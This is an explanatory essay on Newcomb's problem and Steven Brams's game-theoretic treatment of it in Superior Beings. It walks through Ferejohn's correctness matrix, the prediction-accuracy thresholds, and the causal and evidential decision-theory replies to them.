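# Newcomb's problem as a game against an omniscient being in Steven Brams's Superior Beings

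## What is Newcomb's problem, and why did Brams put it in a book about superior beings?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices prepares two boxes according to what he expects a person to do, and that person then takes either one box or both. Two principles of rational choice that each seem plausible lead to opposite decisions, and philosophers have argued over the case since 1969. In his book *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, the game theorist Steven Brams (2007) asks how a being with supernatural powers would fare in games against an ordinary person. He uses Newcomb's problem to study one of those powers, the ability to foresee what the other player will do.

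### The two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The being puts the million in the opaque box if he predicts the chooser will take only that box (one-boxing), and leaves it empty if he predicts the chooser will take both (two-boxing). The chooser decides only after the being has done this.

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, includes a statement of the problem by the philosopher Robert Nozick that adds some stipulations. The chooser has enormous confidence in the being, who has already predicted many other people's choices correctly in the same situation. Both parties know the rules, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. The being also leaves the opaque box empty if he predicts that the chooser will let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. Nozick leaves open what the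 being is. The being might be a graduate student from another planet checking a theory of human psychology, or God.

The table below, the prediction matrix, sorts the possible winnings by what the being predicted.

| | Being predicts one box | Being predicts two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing rests on the dominance principle, which Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) defines as the rule that if one act leads to a better outcome than another in every possible state of affairs, you should choose it. The being has already made his prediction, so the column is fixed and the chooser can't change what is in the boxes. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 in the left column and $1,000 instead of nothing in the right, so it is $1,000 better in each.

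The case for one-boxing rests on the expected-utility principle: choose the act whose payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest sum. Suppose that the being's accuracy, *p*, is 0.9 whatever the chooser does. Then the sums are

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

and one-boxing wins by a wide margin. (The calculation treats every extra dollar as equally valuable to the chooser. Someone for whom the first thousand matters far more than the rest would need different numbers.) The being does not have to be anything like this good, either. Many of Gardner's readers did the arithmetic and found that an accuracy of about 0.5005 is enough to tip the balance.

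A common reply to the dominance argument is that the being will have foreseen anyone who reasons that way, so the two-boxer ends up with $1,000. Nozick thought this too simple. The two-boxer agrees that he will probably end up with $1,000, but he thinks that the opaque box is probably empty and that taking it alone would have left him with nothing.

A better reply would restrict the dominance principle to cases where the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts. In the prediction matrix they are not, since a person who takes one box is much more likely to be in the left-hand column. Nozick formulated this restriction in his original paper but rejected it because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for a disease that kills in the mid-thirties, and the other did not. Whoever inherits the gene also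 inherits a tendency towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic life to a career in baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would show that he probably has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it, and Nozick concluded that the dominance principle gives way only where acts influence the states. He cautioned, though, that anyone who uses a clear case to settle a difficult one must also explain why the difficult one is less clear.

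The distinction between evidence and influence now separates two theories of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an act by how good he can expect the world to be, given that he does it. The standard version, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, weights each payoff by its probability conditional on the act. Evidential decision theorists usually favor one-boxing, because those who take one box can expect to find a million dollars in it.

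According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by its expected effects. Taking the transparent box does not change the contents of the opaque one, so causal decision theorists usually favor taking both. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, treats the problem as a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. In *Decision*, Jeffrey regarded it as an apparent difficulty that he could resolve within his framework. He thought it arises when agents see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions they would promote or prevent if they could.

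### How the problem spread

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 while thinking about the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game Brams later connected to it. Newcomb favoured taking only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. The physicist Martin Kruskal told Nozick about the problem in 1963, and in 1969 Nozick published the first philosophical paper on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick had tried the problem on friends and students. According to Slate, they split almost evenly between the two choices, though almost all of them thought the right answer was obvious.

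Martin Gardner brought Newcomb's problem to a much larger public with his column of July 1973. Nozick wrote the March 1974 column, having agreed to read more than 650 pages of letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 chose one box and 37 chose two. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39 per cent chose two boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

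In one of the letters in Gardner's column, the novelist Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes, even though he fully expected that God would have foreseen his choice and left the opaque box empty. He would at least have shown himself willing to gamble on his own free will and on God's not being omniscient. Religious readings of the problem continued, and Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, considered it the most illuminating illustration of theological fatalism, the worry that if God already knows what people will do, they cannot do anything else.

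### SB and P

Brams, a game theorist and professor of politics at New York University, opens *Superior Beings* by asking how a being who was omniscient, omnipotent, immortal and incomprehensible would act differently from us, and whether we could tell the difference. He complains that traditional philosophy has often described God's attributes so vaguely that they mean little, and he proposes to define each one precisely within a game. The players are SB, the superior being, and P, an ordinary person.

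Brams defines omniscience as the ability to predict the other player's choice before he makes it. An SB who knew no history or chemistry would still be omniscient in this sense if he could always predict what P would do. Partial omniscience is the same ability with some probability of error. Newcomb's being is partially omniscient because its predictions are *almost* certainly right. Theologians may think omniscience requires more than this. Brams expected such objections and invited readers who disagree to propose their own definitions and work out what follows from them.

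In most of the book's games, each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) rather than playing for sums of money. One example is the revelation game, which Brams introduces in chapter 2 and sets out again in *The revelation game*, an article adapted from a 2011 book. SB either reveals himself or stays hidden, and P either believes in him or does not. SB mainly wants P to believe, and secondarily wants to stay hidden. P mainly wants evidence one way or the other, and secondarily wants to believe. In each cell below, SB's ranking comes first.

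| | P believes | P does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| SB reveals himself | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| SB stays hidden | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

Staying hidden is better for SB whatever P does. P can work this out, and since he prefers disbelief to belief without evidence, he does not believe. They end up at (2, 3), although both prefer (3, 4).

Being able to foresee P's choice would not help SB. He would stay hidden whether P believed or not, so P's calculation and the outcome would be the same as before. An ordinary player in SB's position would have done just as well, so P cannot tell from how the game went whether SB could foresee his choice.

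Brams calls a game undecidable if the human player (P) cannot determine from it whether the other player is a superior being (SB). He found that a significant number of games are undecidable because SB does no better in them than an ordinary player would. The term recalls mathematical logic, and the notes to the last chapter refer to Gödel's theorem, but Brams is concerned with what P can determine about his opponent, not with what a formal system can prove. Brams thinks this kind of undecidability may supply a logic for agnosticism. He adds that in some games it would be rational for SB to act arbitrarily to obscure his choices, which leaves P with even less evidence.

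What SB can achieve depends on which powers he has. In the revelation game, foreknowledge is useless to him, but what Brams calls moving power gets him his favourite outcome, belief without revelation. Moving power is the ability to keep the players switching strategies until the other one gives up. The extent of undecidability therefore depends on how many games there are in which none of his powers works. There are 78 distinct games in which two players with two strategies each rank four outcomes, and in 57 of them no outcome is best for both. In the final chapter, Brams classes 24 of the 57 as at least partly undecidable. He also gives a looser count of 31, under which SB cannot be distinguished wherever none of his powers is effective.

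Newcomb's problem is a slightly odd fit for the book. P is usually trying to find out whether he faces a superior being, but Newcomb's chooser knows from the start that he faces a superb predictor, because the being's record is part of the problem. It therefore helps little with the second half of Brams's central question, whether we could know the difference. It bears on the first half, and on what P should do once he accepts that someone can foresee his choice.

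In the last chapter, Brams calls his results "conceptual guides" for thinking about religious and philosophical questions. He does not mean them as evidence about God. He describes the book as "emphatically not a work of science" because it contains no experiments and he could not conceive of testing the supernatural.

### Chapter 3 and its forerunner

Newcomb's problem appears in chapter 3, "Omniscience and Partial Omniscience". After a short section on the effects of omniscience, Brams spends about six pages on the problem, including a section on which of the two principles to follow and whether they conflict at all. He then gives about twice as much space to the Prisoners' Dilemma and to what happens when SB and P can each predict the other. In the preface, Brams promises to use hardly any numbers as quantities, but chapter 3 is an exception. There he uses the players' payoffs to calculate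 how probable a correct prediction has to be, as he recalls in chapter 4, "The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves".

Brams (1975) had already presented this material, in much the same order but with no connection to religion, in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The article began with a resolution by the political scientist John Ferejohn, who sorts the outcomes by whether the prediction is correct, and then turned to the Prisoners' Dilemma. Brams had in mind applications to arms races and the overuse of common resources. The same issue included a response by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, *Comment on Brams's Discussion of Newcomb's Paradox*. Eight years later, Brams made the predictor a superior being, as Nozick's remark about God had more or less suggested.

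Brams corrected minor errors for the second edition, published in 2007, but otherwise left the text unchanged. He had since developed the book's approach to sequential play into a general theory, the theory of moves. He considered rewriting the book in terms of that theory but decided that the underlying argument would stay largely intact.

Brams (2018) returned to the problem in a later book, *Divine Games*, where he discusses it alongside Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the prudent bet. The being there has only "near omniscience". Open's *Playing with God*, a review of that book, objects that game theory assumes common knowledge between the players, and that a divine being would always know things the human does not. This objection has some force when applied to God in general, but it is less convincing against Newcomb's problem, where the rules are stipulated to be common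 knowledge and P knows exactly which fact is hidden from him, the being's prediction.

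## Why does Brams's analysis favour taking one box?

Brams's 1975 article bases its case for one-boxing on Ferejohn's way of sorting the four payoffs, which makes the dominance and expected-utility principles consistent. In Ferejohn's table neither choice dominates the other, so the decision depends on expected utility, which favours taking one box once the being predicts slightly better than chance.

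### Ferejohn's table

Ferejohn's table, the correctness matrix, replaces the columns of the prediction matrix with one for a correct prediction and one for an incorrect prediction.

| | Being predicts correctly | Being predicts incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The top row is the same as before, because a one-boxer finds the million exactly when the being has predicted him correctly. The two payoffs in the bottom row have swapped places, because a two-boxer finds the opaque box empty if the prediction was correct and full if it was mistaken. One-boxing is now $999,000 better in the left column and $1,001,000 worse in the right. Neither row dominates, so the dominance principle no longer favours either choice and cannot conflict with the expected-utility principle.

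Gardner's column of March 1974 had already printed the table as the payoff matrix for the expected-utility argument. Nozick was willing to assume that whether the prediction is correct, unlike whether the box is full, is probabilistically independent of the act, and he agreed that this appears to undercut the dominance argument. He still didn't give that argument up, because of the gene case, so Brams accepts a step that Nozick refused.

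Any case for one-boxing has to come from the being's accuracy, because redrawing the table does not favour one-boxing by itself. If the being predicts by tossing a fair coin, the prediction matrix shows that P should take both boxes, since doing so yields $1,000 more in each column. The correctness matrix shows no dominant choice, but the being is right half the time, so the expected payoffs are $501,000 for both boxes and $500,000 for one. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 under either matrix when the being has no predictive ability.

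### How accurate the being has to be

If the being is right with probability *p* whichever choice P makes, the expected payoffs are

- one-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- two-boxing: 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

One-boxing is better when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is greater than 0.5005. Gardner's readers had found the same figure.

| Accuracy (*p*) | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
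|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

The threshold is close to one half because $1,000 is small compared with $1 million. With *K* dollars in the transparent box and *M* in the opaque one, the threshold is 1/2 + *K*/(2*M*). If the transparent box held $500,000, the being would have to be right more than three times in four for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

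At *p* = 1 the right-hand column has no weight, and P compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Going from an accuracy of 0.999 to perfection widens the gap between the choices by only $2,000, from $997,000 to $999,000. Some philosophers have given a separate argument for the case of a perfect predictor. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* includes one from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would; if he had believed that, he would have left the opaque box empty; so if you were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty. Brams does not need this argument, because he treats omniscience as the upper limit of partial omniscience, and P already has reason to take one box when the being is right 51 times in 100.

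The threshold would move for someone who does not value every extra dollar equally. In a letter to Gardner's column, the political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how much they value additional money. That difference would have to be extreme for P to prefer two boxes against a being who is right 90 per cent of the time. He would have to value the first thousand dollars about eight-ninths as much as a million, and so would also take a certain $1,000 over an 88 per cent chance of a million. Nozick replied that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem need not disagree about ordinary gambles of this kind.

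The being may also be better at predicting one kind of chooser than the other. Let *a* be the probability that he is right about someone who takes one box, and *b* the probability that he is right about someone who takes both. On average, one-boxing then pays 1,000,000*a* dollars and two-boxing pays 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*b*, so one-boxing is better when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.001. If the being is right about 60 per cent of one-boxers and only 45 per cent of two-boxers, P can expect $600,000 from one box and $551,000 from both. If he fills the opaque box for everybody, he is right about every one-boxer but no two-boxers, so *a* + *b* is only 1 and two-boxers get $1,000 more.

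The sum of the two accuracies also explains why the two tables seem to give different advice. Suppose that the opaque box is full with some probability *q*, and that this probability is the same whichever choice P makes. The being is then right about one-boxers with probability *q* and about two-boxers with probability 1 − *q*. These always add up to exactly 1, which is too low for one-boxing, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever *q* is. So if the being is 90 per cent accurate about both kinds of chooser, the probability of a full box cannot be the same for both. Ferejohn keeps the accuracy constant and lets the probability of a full box vary with the choice. (Causal decision theorists deny that probabilities conditional on the choice are the right ones to use.)

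*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) gives a similar diagnosis using Bayes nets, diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. It argues that the two principles belong to different games, that P can be playing only one of them, and that Newcomb's story is too imprecise to determine which. If so, Ferejohn's table removes the conflict by representing only one of the games, and Brams needs a reason for choosing that one.

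### Whether the being controls his correctness

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) compares the two tables and discusses which should represent the problem. The fullest report of Brams's answer is in the philosopher William Lane Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, which cites pages 46 to 52 of *Superior Beings*. According to Craig, Brams accepts the correctness matrix on the assumption that the being has no control over whether his predictions are correct.

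If the being does not control whether his prediction is correct, its correctness is a state of nature, a fact that affects the result but that no player chooses, such as tomorrow's weather. P is then taking a gamble and has no opponent whose aims he needs to consider. If the being does have this control, he is a player, and the prediction matrix is the right table, so the two principles still conflict. But that table is incomplete because it lists only P's payoffs. Brams sees nothing in Nozick's original statement to suggest that the being has this control, so he chooses the correctness matrix.

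Craig qualifies his reading of what control means here with "if I understand Brams correctly". The captions in Brams's book fit Craig's account. Chapter 3 has a "Payoff Matrix for Newcomb's Problem" and, three pages later, a table captioned "Newcomb's Problem as a Decision-Theoretic Problem", which is presumably Ferejohn's. Decision theory in this narrower sense is about a single chooser facing nature, whereas game theory is about two or more players.

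Craig goes further than the condition requires by suggesting that the being may just happen to be right most of the time. But if the being had only been lucky, his record would give P no reason to expect another correct prediction, so P should put the accuracy at about one half and take both boxes. The condition makes more sense if the being is reliable but cannot decide when to be right. A weather forecaster may have a method that works nine days in ten, and may try to be right every day, but cannot make today one of the nine. Anyone who plans a picnic around the forecast can therefore treat its correctness as a state of nature.

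Does Nozick's story describe a being like that? One of his two suggestions fits well. The graduate student from another planet measures people's brains and then applies his theory to them. He cannot make the theory true of P. He could write down the opposite of what it predicts, but that would spoil his own test. God is a harder case. Craig argues that God's true beliefs are not a matter of choice, since he has only true beliefs by nature, and this favours the correctness matrix. But God could also give a false prediction on purpose, to make the game more interesting, and then Craig would use the prediction matrix. (He thinks one-boxing wins there too, provided that God prefers to be right.)

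Nozick does not choose between the student and God, so his story leaves the question open, and Brams argues from that silence. The argument is reasonable for the student, who has no motive to falsify his results, but it fits poorly in *Superior Beings*, where SB elsewhere has preferences and picks strategies to satisfy them. In the correctness matrix SB does neither, and P could just as well be facing a machine with a known error rate.

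The condition that the being has no control over his correctness is also an imperfect guide to whether the sum of his two accuracies favours one box. A being without control might recognise almost every one-boxer and almost no two-boxers, so that the sum is less than 1.001. One with complete control might always choose to be right, which makes both accuracies 1. For Brams, a lack of control removes one reason for the accuracy to change, namely that the being might decide to change it. But once the being has filled the boxes or left one empty, P's choice settles whether the prediction is correct, which is why causal decision theorists object to treating correctness as a state.

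### Accuracy as a given number

Brams's calculation assumes a value of *p* without explaining where it comes from. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) identifies Rapoport's comment on the 1975 article as the first to clarify the problems with assuming an accuracy from outside the situation. Rapoport used Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities as evidence comes in. Weber adds that James Cargile, Isaac Levi and Ellery Eells gave related arguments that the probability of a correct prediction must in principle depend on what the chooser does. Weber also objects on game-theoretic grounds that the accuracy Brams assumes is generally inconsistent with the game's equilibrium, because a being who wants to be right and can work out what P will do should never be wrong.

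If P estimates the being's accuracy from its record, he has to ask what the record shows. According to Weber, the philosopher George Schlesinger denied that any amount of past success could raise P's confidence in the being. That seems too strong, since people rely on past success whenever they trust a forecast. Levi made a narrower objection, which Craig discusses. A good record may show that most people took both boxes when the being predicted they would. P needs to know whether the being predicted two boxes for most of the people who took both, and that does not follow from such a record.

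Most of the being's predictions of each kind can be correct even if he foresees very few of the people who take both boxes. Suppose he predicts one box for a million people, and 900,000 of them take one. He predicts two boxes for only ten people, and nine of them take both. Nine in ten of his predictions of each kind are correct, but he foresees only nine of the 100,009 people who take both boxes. The other 100,000 get $1,001,000 each, so two-boxers do better on average than one-boxers by about $900. Only a record as lopsided as this would reverse the advice to take one box, because a being who recognises nearly all one-boxers has to foresee only slightly more than one two-boxer in a thousand for one-boxers to do better on average.

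Craig thinks Ferejohn's table escapes Levi's objection because the being's predictions do not appear in it. This reply fails because the expected payoffs still depend on how often the being is right about each kind of chooser, which is the information Levi says is missing. Craig has a better answer, which builds on one from the philosopher Terence Horgan. Nozick strengthened the case for one-boxing by supposing that everyone who had taken only the opaque box got the million and everyone who had taken both got $1,000. That record gives P good evidence that the being is highly accurate about both kinds of chooser. Levi accepts one-boxing if the predictor never errs.

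Brams continued to treat the probabilities as given in *Superior Beings*, where he also calculated the thresholds at which cooperation becomes stable in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Using thresholds resolves part of the difficulty, because P does not have to know whether the being is right 80 or 95 per cent of the time, as long as he is confident that the figure is above 50.05 per cent. If the accuracy depends on the choice, as Levi and the others maintain, P has two probabilities to estimate, but he needs to judge only whether they add up to more than 1.001.

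## Would causal and evidential decision theorists accept the argument?

Evidential decision theorists would accept Brams's conclusion, though they do not need Ferejohn's table to reach it. Causal decision theorists would reject the argument, because it treats the correctness of the prediction as a state of nature even though P's own choice helps determine it.

### The evidential answer

Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the act. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), write the value of an act *A* as

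Σ P(*O* | *A*) × V(*O*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, and V(*O*) is how much the agent values each one. States do not appear in the formula, so the answer is the same however anyone labels the columns of a table.

The accuracy *p* in Brams's calculation is a conditional probability of this kind. It is the probability that the being is right given that P takes one box, and also the probability that he is right given that P takes both. In the correctness matrix, *p* simply goes with the left-hand column. In the prediction matrix, its column depends on the act:

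| | Being predicts one box | Being predicts two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Take both boxes | 1 − *p* | *p* |

Multiplying these probabilities by the payoffs gives 1,000,000*p* for one box and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p* for both, exactly as in Ferejohn's table.

In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright explain that Jeffrey introduced probability tables like this one because an earlier framework, Leonard Savage's, attached a single probability to each column. Ferejohn's table gets the evidential answer in Savage's format. That is convenient, but anyone willing to use the conditional probabilities already had a case for one-boxing before Ferejohn redrew anything. (A few philosophers dispute the usual pairing of theories and answers. Spencer and Wells mention Ellery Eells, who argued that evidential theory leads to two boxes,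 and Wolfgang Spohn, who argued that causal theory leads to one.)

### The causal objection

By the time P chooses, the being has either filled the opaque box or left it empty. If the box is full, the prediction was correct if P takes only that box and incorrect if he takes both. If it is empty, the reverse holds. Either way, P's choice determines which column of the correctness matrix he ends up in. The comparison with a weather forecast fails because the being's forecast is about P's choice, whereas going on a picnic does not make a weather forecast right or wrong.

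Causal decision theorists therefore describe the problem using states that the agent knows he cannot influence, which Spencer and Wells call causally act-independent. "The box is full" and "the box is empty" meet this condition, while "the prediction is correct" does not. Let *q* be P's probability that the box is full. Since his choice cannot change the contents, he uses the same *q* for both acts:

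- one-boxing: 1,000,000*q*
- two-boxing: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

The expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher for every value of *q*. If *q* is 0.5, P expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from two. If he knows he is a two-boxer and is nearly sure that the box is empty, both amounts are far lower, but the difference is still $1,000.

A causal theorist could also do this calculation in Ferejohn's table. If P thinks the box is full with probability 0.9, then he thinks the prediction would be correct with probability 0.9 if he took one box, but only 0.1 if he took both. His expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both, so using the table does not commit anyone to one-boxing. Brams gets one-boxing by using the same high accuracy in both rows. A causal theorist would say that this accuracy measures what P's choice indicates about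 the box, not what the choice would bring about.

Early causal theorists knew of the 1975 article, but there is little direct discussion of this argument. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) cites Brams among several writers who had connected the prisoners' dilemma to Newcomb's problem, but he does not discuss Ferejohn's table. Lewis defines the being's reliability much as Brams does, by the probability of a correct prediction given each act, and finds the same threshold of 0.5005. But he takes the threshold to be where causal and evidential theory start to disagree, not where P should change his choice. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), an early statement of causal theory, cites Rapoport's comment on the 1975 article.

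### Whether redrawing the table resolves the conflict

Nozick had already explained in 1969 how the two sets of states are related. The prediction is correct if P takes one box and the opaque box is full, or if he takes both and the opaque box is empty.

We can also define the contents of the box in terms of whether the prediction is correct. The box is full if P takes one box and the prediction is correct, or if he takes both and it is incorrect. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to treat either pair of states as basic. The causal theorist treats the contents as basic because the being settles them before P acts, and P has no influence over them.

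When readers of *Scientific American* proposed the correctness matrix, Nozick answered with the case of a son who avoids an academic career because it would be evidence of a fatal gene. We can redraw the matrix for this case in the same way. The son's career is a true sign if he becomes an academic and his father had the gene, or if he plays baseball and his father did not. The table below rearranges the values that *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* gives for the four outcomes.

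| | Career is a true sign | Career is a misleading sign |
|---|---|---|
| Become an academic | −20 | 100 |
| Play baseball | 95 | −25 |

Neither career dominates any more. If careers are true signs nine times in ten, academic life is worth −8 and baseball is worth 83, so the son should play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning wild. Brams's condition that the being must not control his own correctness does not exclude the case, because nobody controls whether the son's career is a true sign. So redrawing the table hides dominance without resolving the conflict between the principles, and the expected-utility calculation then assumes that the evidential side is right.

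A one-boxer can still deny that the two cases are alike. Nozick conceded that his example was not fully satisfactory, because the son's preference for academic life should already be strong evidence of the gene. If so, his choice may add little to that evidence. The being's prediction, by contrast, is supposed to match P's choice whatever P privately prefers.

In Gardner's column, Nozick also cautioned one-boxers about analogies, including a reader who had written that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. William Bamberger, an economist, came closest to the causal diagnosis. He objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick thought this left open the main problem of how that individual should calculate his probabilities.

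The philosopher Terence Horgan defended the use of the being's accuracy better than Brams did. To work out what would happen if P chose differently, we have to decide what else to keep the same. Lewis keeps the past the same, including the contents of the box, whereas Horgan keeps the being's accuracy the same, so the contents change with P's choice. Horgan argues that P can ignore situations in which the being has predicted wrongly, because P is virtually certain that the prediction is correct. Craig notes that this closely resembles Ferejohn's analysis. Eells replied that the argument is circular. Horgan denied this but later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently reject his way of choosing what to keep the same.

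Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, but the concession seems right. A two-boxer agrees that the prediction is probably correct. He disagrees with the one-boxer about what he would have found in the box if he had chosen differently, and confidence in the prediction does not settle that.

### Whether getting rich counts as evidence

One-boxers can also point to their winnings. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that two-boxers never had a million to take, because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. To test whether one-boxers have to accept this reply, he imagines a being who instead announces that he will fill the box only if he predicts a choice that evidential theory counts as irrational.

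No such game is possible. If one-boxing were the irrational choice, a one-boxer could expect a million, which would make one-boxing rational on the evidential theory. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If the two were tied, the being would never leave a million, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000 and they would not be tied. A predictor can therefore reward people for violating causal theory, and tell them so in advance, but cannot do this for evidential theory. Lewis regretfully concluded that the dispute is a standoff, and that one-boxers can consistently go on treating their wealth as a point in their favour.

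In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection edited by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Spencer describes a later version of this dispute. Two-boxers say that a fair comparison must hold people's opportunities fixed. Among people who faced a full box, those who took both boxes are $1,000 richer than those who took one, and the same is true among people who faced an empty box. Ahmed agrees that a fair comparison must hold opportunities fixed, but he counts something as an opportunity if the agent's confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. By that standard, everyone facing a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are richer on average.

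Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich. This is a good objection to Ahmed's use of the word "opportunity", but it will not persuade someone who thinks evidence is what matters in a decision. As with the columns of the table, the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed.

### Two games or one

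In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. The two are playing different games because each has a different way of building up the joint probability of P's choice and the being's prediction:

- Fearful: P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)
- Realist: P(prediction) × P(choice)

In Fearful's game, the being sets his accuracy for each choice, and P sets only the probability of choosing one box or two. In Realist's game, the being sets the probability of each prediction, and P chooses independently of it. These assumptions are incompatible, because if P takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the being has predicted, the being cannot match P's choice every time. According to Wolpert and Benford, expected utility and dominance no longer conflict once someone specifies which game P is playing. In Fearful's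 game the dominance argument does not apply, and in Realist's game two-boxing also has the higher expected utility.

Like Ferejohn, Wolpert and Benford trace the conflict to how people represent the problem, but they don't choose a representation, as Brams does. They also argue that neither the being's preferences nor his exact accuracy matters to the paradox. His accuracy still matters within Fearful's game, where it is fixed and corresponds to the *p* of the correctness matrix.

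A causal theorist can object that the argument leaves out the most natural reading. There may be only two ways to divide up the probabilities with two variables, but the story has a third, the state of P's brain, which Nozick's graduate student measures and which leads to both the prediction and the choice. The choice and the prediction are then correlated although neither influences the other, as Nozick noted in 1969. P can accept Fearful's figure of 90 per cent and still take both boxes, because he thinks the figure reflects a common cause. Causal and evidential theorists can therefore agree about the probabilities and the causes and still disagree about what to do, so specifying the game more carefully would not settle their disagreement.

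P might, however, be unsure about the causes. Schmidtz and Wright suggest that one-boxing attracts people because the causal structure of the story is as opaque as the box. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but only one if they could not rule out some influence. A small doubt is enough. Let *c* be the probability that P's choice somehow controls the contents, so that one box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,000. If it does not, both boxes pay $1,000 more. One-boxing then has the higher expected payoff when

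999,000*c* > 1,000(1 − *c*)

that is, when *c* is greater than 0.001. A causal theorist with a doubt of one in five hundred should therefore agree with Brams about what to do. Philosophers usually avoid this result by stipulating that P is certain he has no influence.

### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

Both sides agree that dominance reasoning fails for some states. Spencer and Wells give the example of an extortionist who offers not to break a moviegoer's windshield if she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she is $10 better off if she has not paid. But she should pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact and a new one costs $1,000. Two-boxers usually respond, as Nozick did, by restricting the dominance principle to states the agent cannot influence.

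Spencer and Wells, who are themselves two-boxers, think even this restricted principle is false. In one of their cases, an agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expects her not to choose. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 per cent reliable about left-handed ones. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. But agents who use their right hand get $15 on average, while those who use their left get $50, and Spencer and Wells say she should use her left hand.

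They argue for two-boxing on other grounds. If an agent can know which act would in fact pay the most, and would still know it after deciding on that act, she should do it. P doesn't know how much is in the boxes, but he knows that taking both would pay $1,000 more than taking one, and he still knows this after deciding to take both. The agent with the buttons has no such knowledge, because as soon as she decides to press a button with her right hand, she has reason to think the money is in the other box.

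This argument matters for Brams because it does not use a dominance principle, so it does not fail just because Ferejohn's table has no dominant row. A one-boxer would have to deny that the objectively best act is the one that would pay the most. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that one-boxers could also judge the objectively best act by an evidential standard. They find this implausible, since it can imply that an agent objectively ought to take an envelope containing $40 when a box next to it contains $100.

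One-boxers may still ask why causation should matter so much. Huw Price and Yang Liu, whose essay Spencer discusses, present causal theorists with a dilemma. If causation depends partly on an agent's point of view, then P's taking one box may count as causing the million to be there, and both theories recommend one-boxing. If causation is wholly objective, it is mysterious why it should decide what is rational. Spencer's possible reply is that rational agents care about what would happen if they acted, and causation matters because it determines what would happen. This is reasonable, but it relies on the causal reading of "what would happen" that Horgan rejected.

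### A perfect predictor

Lewis, a causal theorist, would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be", even if the being is never wrong, because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million. Perfect accuracy therefore changes nothing in the causal calculation. A two-boxer who is certain that the opaque box is empty compares getting $1,000 from both boxes with getting nothing from the opaque box alone.

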